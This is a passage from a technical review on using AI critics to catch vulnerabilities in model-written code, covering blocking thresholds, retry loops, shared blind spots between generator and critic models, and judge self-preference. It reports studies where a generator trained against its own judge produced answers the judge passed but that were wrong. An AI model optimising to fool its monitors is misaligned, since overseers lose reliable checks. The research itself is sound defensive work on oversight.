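CodeGuru supplied the reward, so the CyberSecEval result partly measures how well the generator learned CodeGuru's rules. The CodeLMSec result is more independent, but CodeQL may look for many of the same patterns. On CWEval, which also requires the code to work, the improvement is consistent with a difference of one task out of 25. The generator had already reached 52% after learning from written examples, and reinforcement learning did not raise that score. But with so few tasks, the test could easily miss a real improvement.

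### Setting a threshold for blocking

Ranking and training compare programs with one another, but blocking depends on whether a program's score falls below a fixed threshold. A miss lets a vulnerability through, while a false alarm wastes time on examining or rewriting safe code. Which type of error does more total harm depends on the threshold, how common vulnerable code is, and how much harm each error does.

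For n programs, with base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the expected cost is:

n · [π(1 − r) × cost of a miss + (1 − π)f × cost of a false alarm]

Suppose a builder has 1,000 functions, of which 5% are unsafe, and each false alarm takes an hour. The table gives the total hours for three thresholds of a hypothetical critic, excluding time spent repairing real flaws.

| Block scores below | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | A miss costs 2 hours | A miss costs 20 hours | A miss costs 100 hours |
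|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never block | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 79 | 619 | 3,019 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 15 | 95 | 125 | 395 | 1,595 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 40% | 5 | 380 | 390 | 480 | 880 |

The threshold that minimizes lost time is 0.2 for minor flaws, 0.5 when a missed flaw takes up 20 hours, and 0.8 when it takes up 100, so a builder has no reason to copy SecCodePRM's fixed threshold of 0.5. A critic that reports the type of flaw could use a separate threshold for each type.

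If the critic returns a reliable probability that code is unsafe, the builder can skip the table and block whenever the probability exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At 1 hour and 20 hours, this is 1/21, or about 5%. But the probability has to be accurate for the code the critic is used on. A critic trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe functions will overstate the risk in ordinary code. If its probabilities are accurate on the balanced data, a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 5% in code where 5% of functions are unsafe.

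### Regenerating until the code passes

A system can respond to a block by having the generator try again, so that a false alarm uses computing time instead of a developer's time. *AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, describes such a system, built for the same 2025 Amazon competition as PurpCode. The competition's rules prohibited static analysis in the finished systems, so AlquistCoder checks the generator's code with a small learned classifier. If the classifier reports a vulnerability, the generator revises its answer.

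The system allows only two revisions, to keep response times acceptable, and returns the second without checking it. It can therefore return code that doesn't meet the safety standards, although Kobza and colleagues summarise the process as regenerating until the answer does. If the classifier flagged 30% of answers at each check, 9% of requests would end with unchecked code. Those would probably be the requests for which the generator is least likely to write secure code.

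Removing the limit would cause a different problem, because each retry gives unsafe code another chance to pass the classifier. Suppose a generator cannot solve a task securely and the classifier misses 20% of its unsafe attempts. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe program gets through is 20% after one attempt, 49% after three and 89% after ten. A retry limit is therefore sensible, but a system that reaches it should withhold the code or pass it to a person.

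### Interrupting the generator with rules

A false alarm can do even less harm if the warning comes during generation. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses security rules instead of a learned critic. It relies on reasoning models usually drafting code in their working notes before they deliver it. In tests of six open models, 52 to almost 100% of the delivered lines had already appeared word for word in a draft.

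SecReason checks these drafts as follows:

1. A parser watches the draft and recognises each statement as the generator completes it.
2. Rules that need only one statement run immediately. One such rule looks for the weak hash function MD5.
3. Rules that follow data between statements run over all the code so far when the generator completes a relevant function or class, closes a code block, or finishes its answer.
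4. If a rule matches, SecReason pauses the generator and inserts a warning with the CWE, the suspect code and advice on fixing it.
5. The generator continues from there and decides whether to change the draft.

No single line in the download function has to look wrong. A data-flow rule could flag the function at its end, because by then `name` has passed from the request to `send_file`. It would not detect the missing ownership check, because the code doesn't define who owns a report.

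Han and colleagues tested repair with two models on CWEval and SecCodeBench, using only tasks where the models had written vulnerable code without help. SecReason raised the share of runs that produced secure, working code from below 15% to between 73 and 98%. In every comparison, it did at least as well as repairing the finished answer, and it used fewer tokens. When a rule wrongly flagged secure code, the interruption also broke working programs less often than repairing the finished answer did.

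These rates are high partly because the researchers calibrated the rules on a corpus of code, and the rates may be lower for flaws that the rules do not cover. They also do not include tasks where the models were already writing secure code. The method needs the full reasoning text, which the providers of GPT and Gemini do not share, so outside developers could not use it with those models.

SecCodePRM could in principle trigger the same interruptions because it scores unfinished code, and it might detect flaws that no rule covers. But it would give the generator only a low score, so the generator would have to identify the flaw itself. The generator can also leave a flaw in place after a correct warning from either source, so the builder still needs a check on the final code.

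OpenAI's Auto-review, which dates from April 2026, judges the Codex agent's actions instead of the code it writes. The consequences of misses and false alarms matter here too, but high recall on dangerous actions would not show that the reviewer can find vulnerabilities. Saving the download function to a project file is an ordinary action, even though the function is unsafe to put on a public server. An agent could also do disastrous damage by deleting the reports folder, even if the command contains no vulnerability. A builder who uses an agent therefore needs to check both its actions and its code.

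## Measuring the blind spots a critic shares with the generator

A critic built on the same model as the generator, such as OpenAI's Codex reviewer, may overlook flaws the generator introduces. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, names this as a risk when one model family both writes and reviews the code.

A critic's ordinary miss rate cannot show how much risk comes from the blind spots it shares with the generator. The critic may miss many flaws in the generator's code only because they are hard to find, and a critic from another company would miss those too.

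### Comparing equally hard flaws

A critic's shared blind spots can be measured as its miss rate on flaws the generator wrote minus its miss rate on equally hard flaws from other sources. A positive difference is evidence of a shared blind spot. If the difference is zero, the critic may still be weak, but it is no weaker on this generator's flaws than on the others.

Finding equally hard flaws is the difficult part. A builder can start with flaws of the same CWE type that other generators wrote for the same tasks, for example from the CWEval programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues collected from 32 models. But a strong generator avoids the obvious flaws, so the ones it does write may be harder for every critic. An unrelated critic that reads both sets can measure this remaining difference. The numbers here are invented:

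| Critic | Misses on generator A's flaws | Misses on other generators' flaws | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as generator A | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Unrelated model | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Generator A's flaws are about 5 points harder for the unrelated critic, so only 10 of the 15 points suggest a shared blind spot. Measuring such a difference takes many flaws. With 100 from each source, the 95% confidence interval around the 10 points would extend about 18 points either way. With 1,000 it would extend about 6. (Both figures treat the four miss rates as independent. The interval is somewhat narrower if the two critics tend to miss the same flaws.)

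The builder also needs safe code from each source. A critic might flag generator A's code less often, whether the code is flawed or safe, perhaps because the style looks familiar. It would then miss a larger share of the flaws in A's code, but a stricter threshold could correct that. If the critic gives a certain flaw the same score as safe code, no threshold can separate the two.

Difficulty also complicates studies of self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own answers. A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score the judge gives its own answer, so that only undeserved praise counts as self-preference.

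For code, Crupi and colleagues compared how many of each model's functions a judge approved with how many passed the tests. This comparison shows whether a judge is too generous to a particular generator, but not whether its individual verdicts are right. If five of ten functions pass the tests and the judge approves only the other five, the measured bias is zero although every verdict is wrong. To find shared blind spots, a builder should count how many faulty functions the judge approves.

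### How often two critics miss the same flaw

Suppose that a builder uses two critics and reports a flaw if either one flags it. A flaw then gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the joint miss rate is:

m₁m₂ + φ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

The number φ (phi) is the correlation between the two critics' misses. It is 0 if one critic's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. For two critics that each miss 30%, the square root is 0.21, and the joint miss rate depends on φ as follows:

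| φ | Joint miss rate | Flaws missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 132 |
| 0.35 | 16% | 164 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 216 |
| 1 | 30% | 300 |

If the two critics' misses correlate at a φ of 0.35, a builder who assumed they were independent would expect 90 missed flaws and get 164. The pair also raises more false alarms than either critic alone, because a flag from either one is enough.

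To estimate φ, the builder runs both critics on the same unsafe programs, counts how many each one misses and how many both miss, and solves the formula for φ. φ describes how much a second critic helps, but it does not prove that the two share a blind spot. Suppose that half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and that each critic misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Even if the critics' errors are independent within each half, 13% of all flaws get past both, and the difference in difficulty alone raises φ to 0.19.

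By the same formula, a better second critic can reduce joint misses about as much as a more independent one. If the second critic missed 15% instead of 30%, and φ stayed at 0.35, the joint miss rate would be 10%, close to the 9% from an independent critic that misses 30%.

### Shared errors on multiple-choice questions

The broadest evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from general knowledge and reasoning tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

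| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of the three wrong options on each HELM question attracted three quarters of the errors, two models with nothing else in common would choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and does not account for question difficulty.

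Comparing pairs of models avoids some of this problem, since every pair on a leaderboard answered the same questions. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by about 8. On HELM, accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models with accuracy one standard deviation above average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. Choosing a critic from another company therefore doesn't guarantee different errors. Two HELM models from Google and Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

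Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each provider as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own provider. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges, which is also good advice for builders of safety critics.

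Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that applies more directly to critics. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models "agree" here if both are right or both are wrong, and the expected value is the agreement rate of independent models with the same accuracies. The two critics that each miss 30% of flaws, with a φ of 0.35, agree on 72.7% of the flaws. Independent critics would agree on 58%, so k is 14.7 / 42, or 0.35. k always equals φ when two critics have the same miss rate.

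Goel and colleagues extended this into a measure called CAPA, which treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities a model gives each option. If one critic gives a piece of code a 90% chance of being unsafe and another gives it 60%, their agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58. If we compared only their verdicts, they would agree fully.

The researchers then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Across all nine judges,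 models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between similarity and marks from 0.35 to 0.65.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of this. If the trend has continued since 2025, a critic from another company adds less protection than it used to. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its ability.

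### How far this applies to code

The 60% from HELM is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. It cannot be used as φ in the formula, because φ describes how often they err together. If a critic can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", two wrong verdicts always agree, so the HELM measure would be 100% for every such critic and useless for comparing them.

The tasks also differ, because a critic reads a solution instead of producing one. The judging experiment by Goel and colleagues is closer to code review, but its judges graded answers to exam questions, where a flaw is a wrong answer rather than a missing check in the code.

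Research on code gives mixed evidence of shared blind spots. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by language models focus on the failures such models typically produce and neglect typical human errors, such as integer overflows. This suggests that models that test code share habits with models that write it. But *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models and found that the kinds of error differed substantially between models. That analysis leaves out programs that run but give wrong results, and vulnerable code usually runs without errors.

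It is also difficult to tell whether two failures have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs from 12 models and treats manual inspection as the most reliable way to find out. A builder can calculate φ from the verdicts alone, but would have to read the missed programs to learn what kind of flaw the critics share.

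The multiple-choice results are therefore a good reason to expect φ to be above zero for code critics, but they don't provide its value. A better test has several judges read the same wrong programs, as in Zhou's experiment, which the next section covers.

### Models that review their own proven flaws

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked models to review vulnerabilities that the same models had written. They are the founders of Cobalt AI, and they used their own tool, COBALT, to find the flaws. COBALT passes suspicious code to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions. A typical example in C reserves memory for n integers:

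```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each integer takes four bytes, so n integers need 4n bytes. If the computer calculates this size with 32 bits and n is 1,073,741,825, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion integers and overwrites other memory as it fills them in. Z3 finds such a value of n.

Five models wrote 250 programs for 50 tasks, and Z3 confirmed flaws in 90 of the programs. In new requests, each model then reviewed its own flawed programs for vulnerabilities. One request failed, which left 89 reviews.

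| Model | Own flawed programs identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| All five | 70 of 89 | 79% |

Like the coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested, these models could often recognise flaws that they had not avoided when writing code. Blain and Noiseux plausibly suggest that models learn to leave out the overflow check because most public C code omits it. Asking the models for secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and made almost no difference for memory allocation. Asking for a review seems to bring out knowledge that a general request for secure code does not.

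So a model that writes flawed code does not necessarily miss the flaws when it reviews that code. But the experiment cannot show whether the models missed their own flaws more often than they would miss other models' flaws. The 19 misses could be shared blind spots or flaws that most critics would miss. Having each model review the other four models' programs would take only 356 more reviews and would provide miss rates for comparison.

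The review also included no safe code, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A model that flagged every program, safe or not, would match Mistral Large's perfect score. The count may also include reviews that called the code vulnerable for the wrong reason. With so few programs, the true overall rate could be from about 69 to 86%, and the differences between models may be due to chance.

CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws, far fewer than the models did. The comparison is biased against CodeQL because COBALT selected the test cases, which left out any flaws that only CodeQL can detect. CodeQL's overflow rules also look for a path from an attacker's input to the calculation. Z3 lets n take any 32-bit value, so its proof does not establish that an attacker can choose n. The line above is also harmless on most current machines, which calculate memory sizes with 64 bits. Blain and Noiseux did confirm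 six of seven selected findings by running the code.

CodeQL works nothing like a language model, but adding it as a second critic didn't help on this set of flaws because it missed all of them. When m₂ is 100%, the joint miss rate equals m₁, which is 21% here. A second critic's independence can lower the joint miss rate only if that critic finds some of the flaws.

### Why a comparison with older code misleads

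The CoV-Eval benchmark appears to contain the missing comparison. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on programs from OpenAI's 2021 Codex and on programs each model had written itself. They list GPT-4o's recall as 99.6% on Codex's vulnerabilities and 63.1% on its own, which looks like a very large blind spot.

The 63.14% recall listed for GPT-4o on its own code is almost certainly mislabelled. GPT-4o wrote 324 programs, of which the benchmark's judge rated 88 vulnerable and 236 safe. No whole number out of 88 gives 63.14%, but 149 out of 236 does. For all 20 models, the listed recall corresponds to a whole number of the safe programs, so it seems to be the share of safe code that each model passed. If so, the real recall can be calculated from the listed accuracy. GPT-4o judged 217 programs correctly, and 149 of those were safe, so it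 must have found 68 of its 88 vulnerable programs, or 77%.

The correction reverses some of the paper's conclusions. Mou and colleagues praise InternLM2-7B and Llama 3 8B for finding 92% of their own vulnerabilities, but the two models probably found 28% and 21%.

The results on Codex's code are misleading for a different reason. That test set has 477 vulnerable programs and only 54 safe ones, so a model can do well by flagging everything. GPT-4o's recall and F1 imply that it flagged 52 of the 54 safe programs. All the false-alarm rates in this table, and the recalls on the models' own code, come from the same kind of calculation:

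| Model | Codex's code: recall | Codex's code: false alarms | Own code: recall | Own code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 96% | 77% | 37% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 89% | 81% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95% | 89% | 61% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 72% | 61% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 93% | 76% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 26% | 30% | 12% |

All six models missed more flaws in their own code than in code from a 2021 model, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. They may have flagged familiar code less readily, or their own code may have looked cleaner. Recall minus the false-alarm rate was higher on their own code for all six, whereas a blind spot would have made it lower. For GPT-4o, this figure was 40 points on its own code and 3 on the 2021 model's.

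Even this is weak evidence against shared blind spots, because the labels for the two kinds of code come from different sources. VC-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, labeled the models' own code, and it agreed with human experts in only 74 to 78% of cases. If VC-Judge and the reviewing model both missed a flaw, the program counted as safe and the review as correct. Using another language model to supply the ground truth can therefore hide shared blind spots.

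### Adding a second model to the review

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a reviewer from another company finds errors that the original model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten sets of conditions. These are the main results for pairs of reviews, in which each reviewer saw only the finished text or code:

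| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| The same mixed pair, without one item that had a failed session | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4, without that item | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair did significantly better than two Claude reviews, but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The improvement may therefore come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different ones.

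The joint-miss formula helps to separate the two explanations. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed 65, which gives a φ of 0.31. Together they found 85 errors, whereas independent reviewers with the same individual totals would have found about 96. The two Claude reviews were probably the first two runs, which found 56 and 37 errors. If so, their φ was about 0.49. If the mixed pair's misses had been that strongly correlated, the pair would still have found about 79 errors. By this estimate, around 15 of the mixed pair's 21 additional errors came from GPT-5.4 finding more than Claude's second run, and only about 6 from its misses overlapping less with Claude's.

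Song's audit of the records found that in one run of Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation, 92% of the listed findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that run and 14 failed sessions. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output, so nobody can verify them. The records from the other models are more complete.

The scoring is also uncertain. A program matched findings to planted errors and gave credit for the right line number even if the reviewer had complained about something else. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Claude still found far more errors in that run than in its other two (56 against 37 and 29), and the headline result uses that run. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found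 44.7 to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0 to 42.7%.

Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer found only two more errors. Outside reviewers also raised false alarms. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of these came from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, and most of that group were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist.

On the ten code modules, Claude's reviews of its own work had the highest F1, at 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same instructions and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. GPT-5.4's advantage came from the tutorials. The code had only 50 planted errors and there was no significance test for this comparison, so the result gives little reason to prefer either reviewer for code.

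The experiment is also a limited test of shared blind spots, which are flaws the generator writes without noticing. Claude planted the errors on purpose and recorded what was wrong with each one, so it already knew how to recognise them. Few of the planted errors, if any, are therefore shared blind spots.

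## Making the critic more independent of the generator

Training a generator against a critic, as SecCoderX does, can make the flaws that the critic misses more common.

### What self-play did to a judge

In the single-author preprint *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured this effect on school mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers are wrong. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem and then judged them without the key. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those it had passed and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%.

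The share of wrong answers that the judge approved rose from 65% to 91%. Zhou calls these approvals false positives; for a safety critic, the equivalent error is a miss. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same, the pass rate did not drift away from the share of answers that were actually correct, so the problem came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

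Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true share of correct answers depends on the share π of answers that are wrong, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f:

gap = πm − (1 − π)f

The gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct can never exceed the share that are wrong. If 5% of a generator's code is unsafe, a critic that missed every flaw would overstate the safe share by at most 5 points. In a run where the model could reason, about 16% of its answers were wrong and the gap after training was only 9 points, but the judge still missed 54% of the wrong answers. A builder who measures only the gap could overlook a high miss rate, so the miss rate needs to be measured separately.

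Zhou then had judges from three developers mark the answers, and counted an answer as passed only if all three passed it.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run, and its average miss rate over three runs was 65%. Independent judges with the same individual miss rates would have passed 47% of the wrong answers, so the panel's failures came mostly from weak judges and less from overlapping errors. The panel was hardly better than Llama alone. It also passed only about 64% of the correct answers, so its verdicts barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

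Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that the panel passed from 41% to 73%. The share passed by a larger Qwen judge, which had played no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

The experiment on code involved no such training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to 120 recent programming problems, and hidden unit tests identified about 70 wrong programs in each of three runs. The three judges passed 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong programs. 16.4% of the wrong programs got past all three judges, which is 2.38 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

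Differences in difficulty may explain part of this excess. Two of the three judges were Qwen models, and one of those was also the generator. The errors were functional bugs, not vulnerabilities. Still, the panel missed fewer wrong programs than its best member did, so a strict panel can help if nobody optimises code against it.

Ranking candidates is also a form of optimisation. When Qwen3-1.7B ranked sets of 16 of its own programs, it approved about 88% of the programs it ranked first, but only 29% of them passed the tests, compared with 27% for programs picked at random. A critic's approval of the program it ranked first is therefore poor evidence that the program is good.

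### Why a vote cannot remove a shared signal

Zhou also gives a mathematical argument that adding votes will not solve the problem. Let s measure how convincing a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i passes it. The argument makes three assumptions:

1. As s rises, each qᵢ(s) rises or stays the same.
2. Among answers with the same s, the judges' verdicts are independent.
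3. The voting rule is monotone, so an additional approval never turns a pass into a rejection, and an answer that every judge approves always passes.

In the proof, each judge gets a random number between 0 and 1 and passes an answer whenever qᵢ(s) is at least that number. If s rises while the random numbers stay fixed, a judge can only switch from rejecting to approving. Under a monotone rule, the panel's decision can then only change from "reject" to "pass". The panel's miss rate is at least q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s), the probability that all three judges approve, so the panel is almost certain to approve when every judge is.

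Suppose that each judge passes 30% of unconvincing wrong answers and 95% of convincing ones:

| Wrong answers | One judge | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvincing | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| Convincing | 95% | 99% | 86% |

Requiring approval from all three judges works well on unconvincing answers. But training the generator against the judges moves its wrong answers from the first row to the second, where every voting rule does badly.

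The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. A critic that attacks the running program should be no more likely to pass it when the source code looks convincing, so the argument does not cover panels that include such a critic. Zhou's data also do not prove that real judges share a single signal. The correlations between the three judges' misses in mathematics (φ between 0.29 and 0.38) are consistent with a shared signal, but they could also arise because the judges find the same problems difficult.

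A misleading comment in the code can lead two models to make the same mistake. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that uses memory after releasing it. A model found the flaw but wrongly explained where the program released the memory. A second model, asked to check that explanation, relied on the same outdated comment and missed the mistake. A judge from another company could be misled in the same way. A builder can prevent this by deleting the comments before one of the critics reads the code.

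### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy keeps the same judge but has it solve each problem before scoring the given answer. With instructions to do this, Qwen3-4B still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first and could pass the given answer only if the two matched, its miss rate fell to 1.2%, even though the given answer was still visible. That test had only 128 problems, but hiding the given answer produced similar miss rates on all 1,319 problems.

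The judge can pass a wrong answer only if it has independently produced the same wrong answer, so its miss rate cannot exceed its own error rate on the problems the generator gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems overall when it could reason, which suggests a limit of about 7%. The limit would be higher for a judge that tends to fail on the same problems as the generator, as a closely related model might.

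Zhou also used this stricter judge as the training reward. The judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented the false progress, but the generator did not become noticeably more accurate.

Code makes the comparison harder because many different programs are safe. One secure download function may check the final path, while another looks up each report by number. The two share almost no text, so requiring an exact match would reject nearly everything. The judge has to decide whether the programs are equivalent, which brings back some of the original problem.

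In Zhou's ranking test on code, having the judge write its own solution first helped much less than in mathematics. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap between the share of picks it approved and the share that worked fell from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points.

Gozel (2026) tested the idea again with newer models in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions to each of four small Python tasks, with each round building on the two best solutions so far. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The table counts solutions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests, in two runs of each experiment.

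| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge solves the task first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the faulty programs joined intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Under ordinary judging, Opus found the line that caused this, described its effect correctly and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed text, so the judge rewarded programs with the same mistake. The other two tasks were so easy that no wrong solution scored highly.

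Testing whether a judge can solve a task itself can show beforehand where the method is risky. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and ran hidden tests on the results, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus solved the interval task once and never solved the duration task. A larger model is not always the better judge for a task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 wrong solutions out of 96.

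The same check also weakens the best result in the table. If Opus solves the interval task only about a third of the time, its perfect record there may have depended on which solution it wrote. Only two tasks were informative, so the study shows that the method can fail but not how often. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges.

Neither study tested vulnerabilities, and there is reason to expect the method to work less well on them. Sun and colleagues found that coding agents can often recognise vulnerabilities they have just written. A model that often writes flaws it could recognise should not use its own code as the standard.

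It would probably be better to have the critic commit to a list of attacks before it sees the code. For the download function, it could read the request and list `../../etc/passwd`, `/etc/passwd` and a report belonging to another user. A test program would then try all three, however convincing the code looked. Zhou mentions tests fixed in advance as future work. The critic would still need to read the code afterwards, because the list would miss attacks that depend on details of the code, such as the weak `startswith` check in an earlier example.

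### Adding a written specification

A critic that receives only the code has to infer what the code should do from the code itself. Zietsman (2026), in *Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that such a review is circular, and that a reviewer from another company reduces the overlap in errors without removing the circularity. The proposed remedy is an executable specification, which states a rule in a form that a program can test. For the download function, one rule could be:

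> Given a report that belongs to Ana, when Ben requests it, then the server refuses.

Neither the generator nor the critic could work out this rule from the function alone. With the rule, an ordinary test can detect the missing ownership check, which would otherwise be a question of what the code was intended to do.

Zietsman's paper is mostly argument, with three small experiments on planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an incorrect leap-year rule, in every review. Bugs that broke the rules of a particular profession were less predictable. In the last experiment, four models reviewed five such functions five times each:

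- One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini found the error every time and the other three models never did. Claude even stated that the swapped values were the official rule.
- Another function ignored a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. All four models missed this in all 20 reviews.

A second model family would have helped with the fuel rule but not with the diagnosis rule. The executable tests caught every bug, but they were bound to because they targeted the planted bugs. Zietsman also did not test how much giving the reviewers the specifications would help them. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models share gaps in knowledge than that the proposed remedy works.

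*VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested written rules more directly. It extracts general security rules from past vulnerabilities and gives the relevant ones to a language model along with new code. One rule, taken from a fix to a messaging library, requires a program to check that a server's certificate matches the server's name. The rule helped the system detect that an unrelated web filter lacked this check.

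On PrimeVul, VulInstruct found 37.7% of the vulnerabilities, compared with about 25% for the best rival, and judged 17.2% of pairs correctly, compared with about 13%. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also valid, so these scores are lower than they would be if only the verdict counted. The rules clearly helped, but the system still missed more than 60% of the flaws, and rules from other projects don't cover application-specific permissions, such as who may read Ana's report.

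A specification also works better as a test than as text for a model to interpret. Jin and Chen gave models a written requirement for every program, and the models still rejected many correct programs. Even a good test covers only the rule somebody thought to write, and if the same model writes both the code and the specification, it may omit the same rule from both. Zietsman adds that some failures, such as those caused by precise timing or a partly broken network, are hard to specify before the system runs.

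### Adding hints from an analyzer

An analyzer can add expert rules without requiring a specification for each program. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues at IBM (2026) studied judges of new code in COBOL, an old language still common in business systems. Experts read the judges' reviews and listed the problems the judges had missed. The judges had particular trouble noticing missing code, such as a check that a file had opened correctly. The researchers then wrote a simple checker for more than 30 of these problems and added its findings to the judges' instructions.

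On 100 new programs with deliberate errors, four judges found 45 to 63% of the problems without hints and 48 to 74% with them. Some of this gain was almost guaranteed, because the hints named many of the problems that the judges then reported.

The way Fandina and colleagues counted the problems matters even more. They did not know the true total, so they counted only the problems found by the checker or by the judge without hints. Combining those two lists would therefore score 100%, compared with 74% for the best judge with hints. The judge with hints may still be useful for explaining the findings or removing false ones, but Fandina and colleagues don't report false alarms.

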